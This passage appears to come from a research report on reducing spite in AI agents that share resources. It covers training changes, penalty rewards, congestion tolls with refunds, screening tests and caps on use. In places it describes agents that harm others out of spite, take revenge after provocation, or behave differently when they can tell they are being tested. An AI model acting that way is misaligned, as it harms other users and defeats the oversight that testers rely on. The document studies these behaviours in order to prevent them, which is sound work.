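Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could filter spiteful examples out of human data, tell human demonstrators how to behave in conflicts, and search for situations that provoke an agent into spite, then penalise the spiteful behaviour.

Developers who want to prevent negative weights would also remove training environments with strategic substitutes, since these can reward spite as a commitment. This is hard for agents that will manage a shared resource, because the task itself usually involves strategic substitutes. A fishing agent, for example, has to learn what to do when others fish more. Its developer could instead train it against opponents that do not back down when they see a spiteful agent, so that spite brings it no advantage.

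Macé and colleagues are not confident that any of this would work on an AI system whose goals already differed from what its developers intended. If an agent's early goals shape its final ones, developers would have to predict both. If the early goals matter little, the choice of reward could still help, but only if the agent comes to want what the reward measures instead of just acting as if it did during training.

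A less spiteful agent may also get worse deals, because rivals have less to fear from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful an agent is or may have decided in advance how to act. They consider efforts to reduce spite only moderately more likely to help than to do harm. Developers would also have to distinguish spite from useful punishment, because an agent that never punishes cannot deter anyone from overusing a shared resource.

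### Rewards for sparing others

A developer can add a penalty for the external cost that an agent imposes. If the agent already has weight $r$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the combined weight is $r+\beta$, so $\beta=-r$ makes the agent selfish and $\beta=1-r$ makes it minimise the social cost. For a spiteful agent with $r=-0.5$, these penalty weights are 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. Even a weight of 0.1 reduced the harm that selfish vehicles did to human drivers in the Ingolstadt simulations.

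The calculation requires knowing $r$, and it assumes that the agent's final preferences match the combined reward. Owners may also refuse to use the penalty. In the harvest game, a user with a final weight of 0.5 earns 11.5 against a selfish partner, who earns 23. If both have that weight, each earns 17.6. A company therefore loses by deploying a considerate agent alone, but both companies gain if both deploy one, so the penalty probably has to be a rule that applies to everybody.

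### Tolls

A toll can influence agents whose objectives nobody else can change, if they care about paying it. The toll here is measured in minutes, as the delay a driver would accept to avoid it. On a road with travel time $ax+b$ at load $x$, a driver in a continuum with weight $r$ acts as if the travel time were $(1+r)ax+b$. A toll of $-r\,ax$ brings this to $ax+b$, the same as for a selfish driver without a toll. A toll of $(1-r)\,ax$ brings it to $2ax+b$, which leads drivers to the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. At $r=-0.5$, the two tolls are half and one and a half times the congestion delay, $ax$.

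On two identical roads with $a=1$ and $r=-2$, a toll of $2x$ cancels the spite, but any toll that rises by more than 1 per unit of load makes the even split the only equilibrium. A fixed toll cannot do this, because charging it on both roads changes nothing and charging it on one road at most moves all the traffic to the other.

These figures assume that drivers enjoy other people's delays but are indifferent to other people's toll bills. If they enjoy those bills too, a toll that rises with traffic gives them another way to hurt everyone on the road. The toll then has to be higher, and when $r$ is below $-1$, the toll makes crowding even more attractive.

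Returning the revenue solves this problem. Suppose the operator divides the toll money equally among all drivers, and the drivers count these refunds too. In the total for all drivers, tolls and refunds cancel, which leaves only travel time. With a toll of $ax$, a driver's own cost on the road is $2ax+b$, and the driver also adds $2ax+b$ to the total. An agent with weight $r$ minimises $(1-r)$ times its own cost plus $r$ times the total, so its perceived cost is

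$$(1-r)(2ax+b)+r(2ax+b)=2ax+b,$$

whatever its weight. This is the same toll that selfish drivers would need.

| What drivers count as the others' cost | Toll that cancels $r$ | Toll that gives the best pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | $-r\,ax$ | $(1-r)\,ax$ |
| Delays and tolls, for $r>-1$ | $\dfrac{-r}{1+r}\,ax$ | $\dfrac{1-r}{1+r}\,ax$ |
| Delays, tolls and equal refunds | $\dfrac{-r}{1-r}\,ax$ | $ax$ |

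The last toll also works when drivers have different weights, and the operator would not need to know those weights. But it relies on drivers weighing money and minutes consistently, for themselves and for others. A vehicle whose software assigns positive value only to others' delays would still need the toll in the first row. A malicious vehicle of that kind ignores its own costs, so no toll would deter it. A toll would also fail to deter a vehicle if its owner paid the toll but the vehicle's objective did not include it.

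### Screening for negative weights

Developers could test agents for spite before letting them use a shared resource, by offering them trades like those that researchers offer language models. The number of victims in the test has to match the size of the group, because a two-player test can miss a small negative weight. For example, an agent trained on relative scores among 101 agents puts a weight of $-0.01$ on each other agent's score. It would refuse to give up 1 point to take 3 from a single opponent, but it would give up 1 point to take 2 from each of 100 opponents.

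Conditional spite is harder to find because an agent that wants revenge may behave well until someone provokes it. Tests therefore have to include opponents that cheat and opponents that appear to cheat by accident. To separate revenge from deterrence, testers could let the agent give up some of its own payoff to punish an offender it will never meet again, when nobody will ever learn of the punishment. An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to do this, so one that does may want revenge, or it may be following a habit from training.

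Testers need to look at individual agents as well as averages, because a population can split into types. A test that finds no negative weights has limited value if the agent can tell it is being tested.

### Limiting the harm an agent can do

Limits on actions work even when the agents' weights are unknown. In the harvest game, with each harvest capped at 4, two users with $r=-0.5$ both take 4 and earn as much as selfish users would. A cap of 3 brings them to the joint optimum. Either cap also removes the gain from a reputation for spite, because a user cannot threaten to take more than the cap.

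Setting the cap requires knowing the state of the resource, because a cap of 3 that is right this year will be too high if the stock shrinks. Caps on use also don't stop agents from doing harm by withholding contributions, as spiteful members do when a group depends on everyone to contribute.

On the two crowded roads, no single driver does much damage, so limiting each driver would achieve little. The operator would have to limit the load on each road, for example by issuing permits for half the traffic. In networks where one route can obstruct many others, the operator would need to change the layout or right of way. If the side road at the junction had priority, an agent on the longer road would delay nobody, so even a very spiteful agent would take the side road.
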